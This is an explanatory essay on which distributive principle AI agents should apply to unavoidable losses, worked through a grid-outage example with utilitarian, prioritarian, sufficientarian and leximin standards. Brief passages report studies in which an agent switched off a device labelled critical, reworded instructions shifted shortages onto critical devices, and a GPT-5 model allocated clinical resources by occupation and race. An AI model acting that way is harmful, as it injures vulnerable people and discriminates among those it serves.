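# Which distributive principle AI agents should apply when losses are unavoidable

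## What it means to divide an unavoidable loss

A distributive principle is a rule for deciding how benefits and burdens should fall among the people a decision affects. In some decisions, there are no benefits to distribute and every option leaves somebody worse off than before, so the only question is who loses and how much. These people are seldom equally well off to begin with, so a loss that one household barely notices can ruin another. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step human direction, have begun to take part in such decisions, alone and in groups. The people who deploy them need to know which principle the agents should apply. The usual candidates are the utilitarian, prioritarian, sufficientarian and leximin standards.

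Load shedding is a clear example of dividing an unavoidable loss. When demand for electricity exceeds supply, a grid operator deliberately cuts off some customers to keep the whole network from failing. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) class load shedding with the siting of landfills and highways as a "public bad", a single outcome that applies to everyone and harms some parties more than others. They argue that the theory of sharing goods cannot be applied to public bads just by reversing the signs. Under a common fairness test for goods, an allocation is unfair if some group could do better by taking its proportional share and acting on its own. That test doesn't work for a public bad, because whatever outcome the group prefers would also apply to everyone outside it.

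Hospitals face the same problem in triage, which *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* defines as sorting patients by the severity of their injuries to save as many lives as possible with limited resources. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight rationing rules in a simulation built from the records of 2,365 patients whom a New York City hospital system put on ventilators in spring 2020. Each rule has critics. Rules that rank patients by predicted survival may disadvantage chronically ill patients, and the predictions are unreliable. First come, first served favours people who can reach a hospital quickly. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, including patients whom a ventilator is unlikely to save.

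It is less clear that losses from budget cuts are unavoidable. In 2025 an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency built an AI tool that flagged more than 2,000 Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation, though staff made the final decisions. Somebody had to lose only because officials had already decided to make cuts. Whether a loss is unavoidable depends on which options are considered, so an agent that considers only the options it is given may miss a better one.

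AI agents do not yet decide which districts lose power. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. Researchers have gone further in simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a language-model agent that diagnoses grid failures and has load curtailment among its tools. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) put nine language models in charge of a simulated home during power cuts. One model switched off a fridge labelled "critical". The experimenters also had a program rewrite the agents' instructions. The new wording led qwen3.8-27b to shift some of the shortage from the car battery, which kept more charge (28% instead of 20%), to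 critical devices, which had less of their demand met (62% instead of 84%).

### Four districts and four outage plans

Suppose several AI agents run a grid serving four districts of equal population, A, B, C and D, and supply falls short. Each district has a welfare level, a number that measures how well off it is overall and can be compared across districts. Before the shortage, the levels are 100, 60, 30 and 12. These levels are the baseline, and a district's loss is how far its level falls below its baseline. The threshold for having enough is 25, so D is already below it and C is only slightly above. The agents must adopt one of four plans. The table gives each district's final level under each plan, with its loss in brackets.

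| | A | B | C | D | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 60 | 30 | 12 | |
| Plan 1 | 100 | 60 | 24 (−6) | 6 (−6) | 12 |
| Plan 2 | 92 (−8) | 54 (−6) | 24 (−6) | 10 (−2) | 22 |
| Plan 3 | 90 (−10) | 52 (−8) | 26 (−4) | 6 (−6) | 28 |
| Plan 4 | 70 (−30) | 45 (−15) | 20 (−10) | 12 | 55 |

Under the utilitarian standard, the agents choose the option with the largest total welfare, which is the one with the smallest total loss. That is Plan 1, with a total loss of 12.

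Under the prioritarian standard, agents choose the plan with the largest sum of weighted welfare, where a unit counts for more the worse off its bearer is. The priority parameter sets how much more. At zero, the weights are equal and the standard becomes utilitarian. With logarithmic weights, a unit counts in inverse proportion to its bearer's welfare level, and agents choose Plan 2 because the four units D gains relative to Plan 1 outweigh the fourteen that A and B together lose.

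The sufficientarian standard prioritises keeping parties above the threshold for having enough. In its headcount version, the agents minimise the number of districts below 25. They choose Plan 3 because it leaves only D short, while every other plan leaves both C and D short. Another version measures the districts' total shortfall from the threshold and may favour a different plan.

Under leximin, the agents make the worst-off position as good as possible, then break ties by comparing the second worst-off position, and so on. Maximin is the same rule without the tie-breaking. D stays at 12 under Plan 4 and falls to 10 or 6 under the others, so the agents choose Plan 4, although the districts lose 55 in total.

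Four agents could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still each vote for a different plan, and better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

### Welfare, resources and positions

The numbers in the table stand for welfare, not resources such as electricity, money or goods. The same resource loss can harm one person much more than another. Six hours without power is a nuisance in a house with a generator but an emergency in one where somebody depends on a breathing machine.

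*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which the same total loss was divided in two ways. Over one synthetic day, a controller had to withhold 76.51 megawatt-hours. It withheld 49.72 from customers with medical or accessibility needs and 26.78 from everyone else. With a rule that overrode the controller when the disparity grew too large, the total was still 76.51, but the protected customers lost 14.22 and the rest lost 62.29. The two days are equally bad in megawatt-hours, but the second is almost certainly better for welfare, since losing a unit of power does more damage to people who need it for medical reasons.

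A utilitarian who measures welfare would thus prefer the second day even without special concern for the badly off. There are two separate reasons to spare district D in the outage example. An hour without power may reduce D's welfare more than A's, and a given loss of welfare may matter more when it falls on D. The first is a matter of fact, and the table already includes it. The four standards differ only on the second. An agent that multiplies D's welfare loss by a poverty factor because outages hit poor districts harder counts that effect twice.

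Engineers understandably tend to mix the two measures. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) notes that repair plans built for efficiency can leave small or isolated communities without power for longer, and that the impact of an outage depends on both how much service is missing and how vulnerable the affected people are. Its "horizontal fairness" asks for a similar share of demand to be served at every location, which is a standard for resources. Its "vertical fairness" gives more weight to unmet demand in vulnerable communities, which moves towards a welfare standard, using an index of social vulnerability as a stand-in for welfare. The paper's utilitarian benchmark minimises the cost of restoration, a narrower aim than maximising total welfare. In tests on a model network, some plans met both fairness benchmarks at a lower cost than the plan for horizontal fairness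 alone, so fairness aims do not always conflict, although the numbers in the outage example make them do so.

Unequal starting points occur in practice. *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (2025) cites a study of New York City between 2017 and 2020, in which outages from rain and snow lasted an average of 12.4 hours in the most socially vulnerable neighbourhoods and 7.7 hours in the least vulnerable.

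When districts start with different amounts, the size of a district's loss doesn't show how well off it ends up. Under Plan 4, A loses 30, far more than any other district, and still ends up better off than all of them. D loses nothing and is still the worst off. A fares worst if we compare losses and D fares worst if we compare final positions, and it is disputed which comparison should count. Under Plan 1, by contrast, C and D each lose 6, but that is a fifth of what C had and half of what D had.

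### The need for a common scale

All of this assumes that a unit of welfare in C equals a unit in D. Many economists have denied that such comparisons mean anything, because each of us has direct access to only one mind. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) names Lionel Robbins (1932) as a very influential opponent of these comparisons.

Without comparing welfare across people, it is hard to find a satisfactory rule for choosing between options that affect them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, start from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, by which no satisfactory rule of this kind can rely only on how each person ranks the options. Amartya Sen showed that adding how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help if those strengths cannot be compared across people. Of the rules that Blackorby and Bossert define,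 only dictatorships, which follow one person's welfare and ignore everybody else's, can work from rankings alone. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also holds that questions of distribution need the comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) partly disagrees, arguing that the claim "social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare" is false on a narrow reading but true on a broader one.

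The standards do not all need the same comparisons. As Harsanyi explains, a utilitarian must compare differences in welfare (is this loss to C bigger than that loss to D?) and can do without comparing levels. Maximin requires levels (is D worse off than C?) and can do without differences. The outage example makes it easy to see what goes wrong when a comparison is faulty:

- Suppose that D's welfare has been overstated or understated by a constant, and the correction adds 20 to each of D's figures. No loss changes, so a utilitarian agent stays with Plan 1. A leximin agent moves from Plan 4 to Plan 3, because C is now the district to worry about.
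- Suppose instead that D's units were too coarse, and the correction multiplies D's figures by ten. D's losses are now ten times as large, and the utilitarian agent moves from Plan 1 to Plan 2.
- Add 100 to the level of every district. All the losses stay the same, and so does the order from best off to worst off. The prioritarian agent with logarithmic weights nevertheless moves from Plan 2 to Plan 1.

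The last result reflects a general fact, which is that the ways we can add up welfare depend on the information we have. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates which methods are available with which information. Comparable units permit a sum, comparable levels permit a rule about the minimum, and a sum of logarithms needs a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero point. The headcount standard requires that somebody can tell which side of the threshold each district falls on.

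Harsanyi defends the comparisons by arguing that people's welfare depends on their resources and their psychological make-up, and that the laws connecting these to welfare are the same for everyone. We know those laws badly and will make mistakes, especially about people whose culture and background are far from our own, but a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure other people take in an esoteric form of abstract art. But he thinks philosophers and economists have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. A power cut is an ordinary calamity, and the harder practical problem for a grid agent is that it will work from a proxy, and a biased proxy can change the plan as easily as the corrections above.

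### When several agents decide

An AI collective is a set of AI agents whose separate decisions jointly determine who gains and who loses. One agent may schedule the repair crews, another may run the batteries, and two more may buy power from neighbouring grids. Perhaps none of them sees all four plans together. If each agent makes a decision that takes 1.5 units from D, and considers that loss tolerable, D falls from 12 units to 6 even though no agent chose that result.

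The term "AI collective" is looser than "collective agent". *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to view a group as one unified agent, but an AI collective can do harm without meeting any such condition. It also doesn't need a central observer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that when agents answer to different people and organisations, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system. Interaction between agents also has effects of its own. In the *Physics of Agents* (2026) experiments, groups of language-model agents discussed a question over eight rounds. Some groups reached consensus, while others split into opposing camps or held only weak opinions. Testing each agent alone is therefore a poor guide to what a group of them will do to district D.

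One remedy is to give all the agents the same normative reference, a written standard that they are trained on or consult and that people use to judge their conduct. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how norms can also emerge in groups of AI agents through repeated observation, imitation and learning, with risks as well as benefits. Unlike those norms, a written reference has an author, and an auditor can compare it with what the agents did.

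That comparison requires inferring an agent's values from its choices. An agent's revealed preference is the ranking of outcomes that its choices imply, as opposed to the values it states. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* reports 30,618 decisions in which a GPT-5 model allocated clinical resources between patients with identical need, prognosis and expected benefit. An indifferent chooser would pick each patient about half the time. The model picked patients in high-status occupations over those in hourly or service work 30.5% of the time, and Indigenous patients over White ones 80.7% of the time. These choices reveal preferences based on occupation and race, whatever the model might have said about equal treatment.

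### What all four standards leave out

None of the four standards allows such a preference. They all satisfy what Blackorby and Bossert call anonymity, which means that if two parties swap positions and nothing else changes, the new outcome is as good as the old one. Some critics think this goes too far. The agent that works for district A may owe A's residents something it does not owe to others. D may hold a contract for uninterrupted supply, or B may have caused the shortage by ignoring a request to save power. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) handles such points by separating the question of which people have equal moral claims from the question of what pattern the distribution among them should follow. The four standards address only the second question.

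They also depend only on the welfare in each outcome, a restriction economists call welfarism. Liberty and autonomy then matter only so far as they make people better off. Blackorby and Bossert's defense of the restriction is hard to dismiss. They argue that if one option is better than another, it should be better for at least one person, because a principle without this condition can recommend changes that help nobody and may do harm.

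The case against it is that people also care about the grounds on which somebody makes them lose. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the US government had acted unconstitutionally when it cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, which officials had picked out with the help of ChatGPT. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that McMahon found the officials lacked the authority to cancel the grants and had discriminated against the recipients' viewpoints. The software's role in classifying the grants was no defence. If officials with proper authority had chosen the same grants by lot, the charge of discrimination would not have applied, but every recipient would still have lost the same grant. If the recipients ended at the same welfare levels in both cases, the two cancellations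 would be equally good by all four standards.

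## The utilitarian case: make the total loss as small as possible

If wᵢ(x) is the welfare level of party i under option x, agents that follow the utilitarian standard maximise the total

W(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x).

The four districts start with a total of 202 units and keep 190 under Plan 1, 180 under Plan 2, 174 under Plan 3 and 147 under Plan 4. Plan 1 is the utilitarian choice because it has the smallest total loss, although all of that loss falls on C and D, the two poorest districts.

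The case for accepting this begins with the losses under the other plans. Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 4 spares D six units but takes 49 more from everyone else, including four from C, which is also poor. Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 2 spares D four units but takes 14 more from A and B. A unit of welfare is by definition the same amount of good for whoever has it, so a utilitarian sees no reason to discount those 14 units because A and B are richer.

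The utilitarian standard also suits agents that decide separately. If four agents each take 1.5 units of welfare from D, each can count its own 1.5 without knowing how well off D is, and the four figures add up to the total loss of 6. Under a prioritarian standard, the last 1.5 counts for more than the first because D is worse off by then, so each agent has to know what the others have taken. The advantage is smaller in practice. A fourth hour without heating may hurt more than the first, in which case an agent that doesn't know about the first three will underestimate the welfare loss.

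None of this explains why agents should add welfare levels rather than combine them some other way, and the classical utilitarians did not explain it either. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person but never argued for summing, and that John Stuart Mill said little more. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for summing in 1955.

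### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes and known probabilities. Each person has a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is also an overall ranking. Greaves sets out three conditions:

1. The overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each person's ranking obeys them too.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. This is a Pareto condition.

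The best-known axiom is independence. If lottery p is better than lottery q, then a coin toss between p and any third lottery is better than a coin toss between q and that same lottery. When a ranking obeys all the axioms, we can give every outcome a number, its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that better lotteries always have a higher average utility.

From these conditions Harsanyi derived a weighted sum. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

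- If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall. The overall value of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities.
- Now toss a coin to decide between lotteries p and q. Each person's expected utility from the toss is halfway between what p and q offer that person. By the first condition, the overall value of the toss is also halfway between the values of p and q.
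- The overall value must therefore move in a straight line as the individual utilities do, whatever the odds. A formula that gives extra weight to low utilities is curved and fails this test. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which changes no ranking) passes.
- The Pareto condition also makes every weight positive, provided that each person can gain while the others stay as they are.

The theorem does not make the weights equal, so Weymark (2012; first published 1991) calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can rescale until every weight is one, but we still have to compare welfare between people to know that the rescaled units are equal amounts of it. Harsanyi's separate argument, about an observer with an equal chance of being anyone, addresses equal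 weights more directly.

A small gamble illustrates what the theorem rules out. The agents can leave C and D at 9 units of welfare each, or attempt a repair that will leave one of them at 16 and the other at 4, with equal chances. Each district's expected welfare is 10 units with the repair and 9 with the safe option. If expected welfare measures how good a lottery is for a district, the repair is better for both, and by the Pareto condition it is better overall. But an agent that ranks outcomes by the sum of the logarithms of welfare prefers 9 and 9 to 16 and 4, whichever district gets the 16, so it chooses the safe option even though this gives both districts lower expected welfare.

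Opponents of the theorem draw the opposite lesson, because we know in advance that the repair will leave some district at 4. It looks good for both only because we don't know which. Greaves cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue for this reason that we should decide as we would with full information and give up the Pareto condition for lotteries. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object to the same condition because a person's ranking of lotteries depends on beliefs about the facts as well as tastes. They hold that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

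Peter Diamond criticized the first condition in 1967. If one of two identical districts must lose six units, the outcome is equally bad whichever district loses. The expected-utility axioms therefore imply that tossing a coin is neither better nor worse than simply picking one. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both districts a chance of avoiding the loss.

These doubts are serious, but giving up either assumption also causes problems. An agent that gives up the Pareto condition will sometimes impose a lottery that gives every person it serves worse prospects than an available alternative. An agent whose overall ranking breaks the independence axiom may make a plan and then, partway through, rank abandoning it above finishing it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

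### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because it yields a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not measure welfare.

Utilities depend on attitudes to risk as well as on how good the outcomes are, because we construct them from gambles. A person's worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. An outcome in between has utility p if getting it for certain is exactly as good for that person as a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Somebody who is cautious about welfare itself may prefer 11 units of welfare for certain to an even chance of 6 or 20, although the gamble averages 13. That preference would fit a utility equal to the logarithm of welfare rather than to welfare itself.

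If everybody in the four districts were cautious in this way, Harsanyi's sum could be a sum of logarithms, and the agents would choose Plan 2. All three conditions would hold, and the agents would be following the prioritarian standard. Weymark's later article, *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, meaning it only ranks outcomes. Harsanyi needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between outcomes are also meaningful.

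Greaves defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She tentatively concludes that, before decision theory, the word "welfare" did not name a quantity with a definite scale, so Harsanyi could not have confused that quantity with something else, as the objection assumes he did. People could often say which of two lives was better for someone, but there were several ways to put numbers on that ranking, and the meaning of "welfare" did not settle which was right. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose the scale that comes from risk and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale.

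Her reply saves the theorem only for a scale derived from people's choices under risk. That scale already reflects their caution about very bad outcomes, so a fall that terrifies D's residents counts as a large loss. An agent on a real grid will more probably have an index built from income, health and housing data. The theorem doesn't support adding up those scores, because nobody derived them from choices under risk.

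### Losses of money

Utilitarians usually favour the poor when the loss is in money, even though Plan 1 makes them look indifferent to poverty. An extra pound does less for somebody who already has many, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

A common model treats a person's welfare as the natural logarithm of their money. In this model, losing 1,000 lowers the welfare of someone who has 10,000 by about 0.105 units, and that of someone who has 100,000 by about 0.010. The richer person would have to lose 10,000 to lose the same amount of welfare as the poorer person does from losing 1,000. A utilitarian agent would therefore let the richer person lose 9,000 to save the poorer one from losing 1,000, even though nine times as much money is lost.

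In 1897, Francis Edgeworth worked out what this means for taxation. To raise a fixed sum with the smallest total sacrifice, a government must tax people so that the last pound it takes from each hurts them equally, a rule called equal marginal sacrifice. If one person would feel an extra pound of tax less than another, shifting a pound of tax to that person reduces the total sacrifice. When everyone's welfare depends on money in the same way, the government takes from the richest until they are level with the next richest, then from both, and so on until it has raised the sum.

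For example, three households hold 100,000, 60,000 and 10,000 and must lose 50,000 between them. Under equal marginal sacrifice, the first two both end at 55,000 and the third loses nothing. With logarithmic utility, the total welfare loss is about 0.68 units, compared with about 1.04 if each household lost the same percentage of its holdings. Equal marginal sacrifice differs from equal sacrifice, under which every household loses the same amount of welfare. With logarithmic utility, equal sacrifice means taking the same percentage from each household, so the poorest would lose almost 3,000.

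Edgeworth had doubts about putting the rule into practice, partly because people who expect to lose most of what they earn may earn less. That worry matters less in a single unforeseen shortage. It matters more if agents apply the rule every week, because a district that saves for its own backup power would learn that its savings make it the first to be cut off.

The calculation needs a common unit of welfare. Ng borrows another idea from Edgeworth and uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

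### Income weights in official guidance

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a pound as a pound, whoever gains or loses it. Some governments let analysts adjust for diminishing marginal utility. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current British guide to appraising public spending, gives this formula:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households. The exponent is an estimate of how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. An exponent of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, and an exponent of 0 makes every weight equal to 1. With an exponent of 1.3, a loss of £1,000 counts as about £2,460 for a group on half the median income and £410 for a group on twice the median. Weighting is optional, but analysts who use it must also show the unweighted figures.

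The Green Book weights can reverse a decision about who loses power. Suppose a household on twice the median income would pay £10 to avoid a cut, and one on half the median would pay £4, mostly because it has less money. An agent that minimises unweighted costs cuts off the poorer household. With the weights, the costs become about £4.06 for the richer household and £9.85 for the poorer, so the agent cuts off the richer one.

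The weights understate the harm of ruinous losses, because they value every pound lost as if the person still had the group's present income. Under the logarithmic formula, somebody who loses half of everything suffers about 39% more than the weight implies.

The United States adopted similar weights and then dropped them. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that the revision allowed agencies to weight benefits and costs by income, with an exponent of 1.4, but still required unweighted estimates. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003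 version, which OMB did the following month.

Even a single government uses different exponents. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* assumes 1.0 when comparing richer and poorer generations, while the Green Book's welfare weights use 1.3. The choice matters because a group at half the median income gets a weight of 2 with an exponent of 1.0, 2.46 with 1.3 and 2.64 with 1.4.

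Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft for OMB, argues against the American weights in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. He says that efficiency and fairness are separate aims, and that a single weighted figure hides how far a regulation serves each. He thinks it would be better to report who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to elected officials. He also thinks the evidence for the weights is weak. Even if an extra dollar means less to someone as they grow richer, it does not follow that it means less to a rich person than to a different, poorer one. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* similarly criticises the weights for assuming that everybody's welfare depends on income in the same way.

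Cordes is right that readers should see both sets of figures. But equal weights are not neutral for anyone who cares about welfare, since they imply that £1,000 matters as much to a millionaire as to a pensioner who can't pay for heating. Unweighted analysis makes more sense if the government later compensates the losers through taxes and benefits. That justification doesn't apply to an agent that can switch off a district but cannot send it money.

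### The separateness of persons

A patient may sensibly endure a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as though its members made up a single person. Sparing A and B any loss does not compensate D's residents for the six units they lose under Plan 1. Thomas Nagel made a similar criticism in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). In a later essay, "Equality", he proposed that we consider each outcome from each person's point of view separately and seek the one least unacceptable to the person with most reason to object.

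Utilitarians reply that Plan 1 is bad for D but less bad overall. They don't claim that A's gain compensates D. Harsanyi's theorem starts from separate rankings of what is good for each individual, and the sum follows from conditions on how the overall ranking should respond to them, so the theorem doesn't rely on an imaginary super-person. Prioritarians also let a large enough gain to some people outweigh a loss to others, so if all such trades are wrong, both standards fail.

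The outage example also shows that the objection is easy to misapply. If we treat each district as a single party, a utilitarian can defend Plan 1 without adding anything up:

- Under Plan 2, D would keep four more units, but A alone would lose eight.
- Under Plan 3, C would keep two more, but A alone would lose ten.
- Under Plan 4, D would keep six more, but A alone would lose thirty.

In every comparison the largest single loss counts in favour of Plan 1. Plan 1 troubles people because D is so much poorer than A, and that is a reason to give the badly off extra weight. The fact that A and D are separate people does not by itself determine which of them should lose. The objection is much stronger when the utilitarian relies on many small losses to outweigh a severe one.

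### People who gain less from the same resources

Sen's best-known counterexample appears in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). One person, because of a disability, gets half as much welfare as another from any given income. Maximising total welfare would mean giving the second person more money, since each pound does them more good. The disabled person would then be worse off because of both the disability and the smaller income.

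The problem is at least as severe with losses. Two people each have 60 units of a resource and must give up 30 between them. The first person's welfare is the logarithm of the amount held, and the second person's is twice the logarithm. Total welfare is largest when the first has 30 and the second has 60, so the person who was already worse off bears the entire loss. Splitting the loss evenly would give a total of 11.42 instead of 11.59. Diminishing marginal utility, which protected the poor in the tax example, does not protect the first person here. Sen concluded that a person who is worse off at every level of income should receive more income than others, but utilitarianism can require the reverse.

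One reply is that disability often makes resources more valuable to a person, as electricity is to somebody on a breathing machine. In such cases, a utilitarian agent would protect the disabled person first. Sen's case requires somebody who is badly off and also gains little from each extra unit of a resource, as is true of some of the chronically ill patients who fare badly in ventilator triage.

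Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. They point out that sparing the first person in the example would impose a larger welfare loss on someone else, who has done nothing to deserve it.

Abba Lerner offered a way around the problem in 1944. A government rarely knows who turns money into welfare efficiently. If everyone is equally likely to be the efficient one, an equal division gives the highest expected total welfare, so a utilitarian without this information should treat the two people alike. The defence works only while that information is missing. An agent with detailed records of each household's health and habits could estimate who gains least from an hour of electricity, and the better its estimates, the more consistently it would cut off the people in Sen's example.

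## The prioritarian case: count a loss for more when its bearer is worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew wide attention to the prioritarian view in a 1991 lecture. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) begins with a choice described by Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, the first healthy and the second with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb, where the first child would flourish, or to a city, where the second could get special treatment. Parfit puts the first child's welfare at 25 in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the second child's at 9 in the suburb and 10 in the city. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30, but Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the second child, even though the benefit is smaller.

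Nagel called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit saw a different reason for it, based on what he called the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, helping the second child matters more because of how badly off that child is, whether or not a sibling is doing better. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

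The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the view its usual mathematical form. Each option x gets the score

V(x) = g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(wₙ(x)).

The function g is strictly increasing, so extra welfare always raises the score. It is also strictly concave, so each further unit for the same person raises the score by less than the one before.

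Any function of this kind satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition, which separates prioritarians from utilitarians. The condition favours a transfer from someone with more to someone with less if nothing is lost in the transfer, the two don't swap ranks and nobody else is affected (Adler 2013, *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*). Suppose the agents could adjust Plan 1 so that A ends at 99 instead of 100 and D at 7 instead of 6. The total would still be 190, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but a prioritarian would prefer the adjusted plan.

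Adler argues for the condition from the premise that each person has a claim to the outcome in which they are better off. In the adjusted plan, A's and D's claims each concern one unit of welfare, so if being badly off strengthens a claim at all, D's is stronger. Utilitarians can deny that being badly off strengthens a claim, but then they have to say that D's poverty is irrelevant even when everything else is equal.

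The Pigou–Dalton condition also rules out Plan 3, the plan chosen under the headcount standard. Moving two units from D to C in Plan 2 makes the outcome worse, because D is poorer. Taking two more units each from A, B and D makes it worse again and produces Plan 3. Every prioritarian therefore prefers Plan 2 to Plan 3, whatever weights they use.

### The priority parameter

Infinitely many functions are increasing and concave. Adler favours a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which a single priority parameter, γ (gamma), sets the strength of the priority. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review essay on Adler's work, gives the formula:

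g(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or the logarithm of w when γ = 1.

A small gain or loss at level w then has a weight of 1 ÷ w^γ. At the baseline levels of 100 for A and 12 for D, a unit counts about 2.9 times as much for D as for A when γ is 0.5, 8.3 times as much when γ is 1, and 69 times as much when γ is 2.

The next table scores the four outage plans. It leaves out constant factors, which don't affect the ranking. At γ = 2 the function is −1/w, so the best plan has the smallest sum of 1/w.

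| γ | Score | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum of levels | 190 | 180 | 174 | 147 | Plan 1 |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 25.09 | 25.00 | 24.25 | 23.01 | Plan 1 |
| 1 | Sum of logarithms | 13.67 | 13.99 | 13.50 | 13.54 | Plan 2 |
| 2 | Sum of reciprocals (lower is better) | 0.2350 | 0.1711 | 0.2355 | 0.1698 | Plan 4 |

The agents switch from Plan 1 to Plan 2 when γ is about 0.55, and from Plan 2 to Plan 4 when it is about 1.94. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. An instruction to "be prioritarian" that doesn't specify γ therefore excludes only Plan 3. One agent could follow it by putting the whole loss on C and D, and another by taking 30 units from A so that D loses nothing.

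### Priority is not the diminishing value of money

The income weights in the Green Book look like Atkinson weights, but they reflect the fact that extra money benefits people less the richer they are. Parfit compares this diminishing marginal utility of resources with the prioritarian claim that utility itself has diminishing marginal moral importance. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, note that when economists use a curved function of incomes, they typically attribute the curve to the diminishing utility of money, and the underlying standard is still utilitarian.

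An agent can accept both claims. In the earlier example, where two people each lose 1,000, the poorer one loses about 10.5 times as much welfare as the richer one. A prioritarian with γ = 1 also gives each unit of the poorer person's welfare more weight, which raises the ratio to about 13.2.

The distinction matters most when money or power does less for the people who are worse off. In the earlier version of Sen's example, the first person gets half as much welfare as the second from any amount of the resource, so a utilitarian takes all 30 units from the first. With γ = 1, a prioritarian takes 15 from each, because doubling someone's welfare adds the same constant to its logarithm at every level, which can't affect the choice. With γ = 2, the first person gives up about 5 units and the second about 25. Priority for the worse off answers Sen's objection only if it is strong enough. At γ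 = 0.5, the first person still gives up about 22 of the 30 units.

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether the two standards are distinct. If a prioritarian adds up the square roots of welfare, we could call the square root "welfare" and describe the same agent as a utilitarian. Prioritarians answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we should settle how to measure welfare before asking how to distribute it. Parfit assumes this when he stipulates that a rise from 99 to 100 benefits a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. The answer is sound as long as nobody has already built the priority into the agent's welfare index.

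### The levelling-down objection

One reason to give priority to the worse off, rather than value equality in itself, is what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. Suppose that after the agents adopt Plan 4, a further fault brings A, B and C down to 12, level with D. D gains nothing and everyone else loses. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that the fault made things better in one way, because it removed the inequality. Parfit's starkest example is blinding people who can see, in a way that does nothing for the blind.

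Most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, so they can add that the fault was terrible overall. That doesn't answer the objection, which is that nothing about the fault was good. Prioritarians avoid this problem. They think it is bad that D is at 12 because D could have been better off, and making the other districts worse off doesn't change that.

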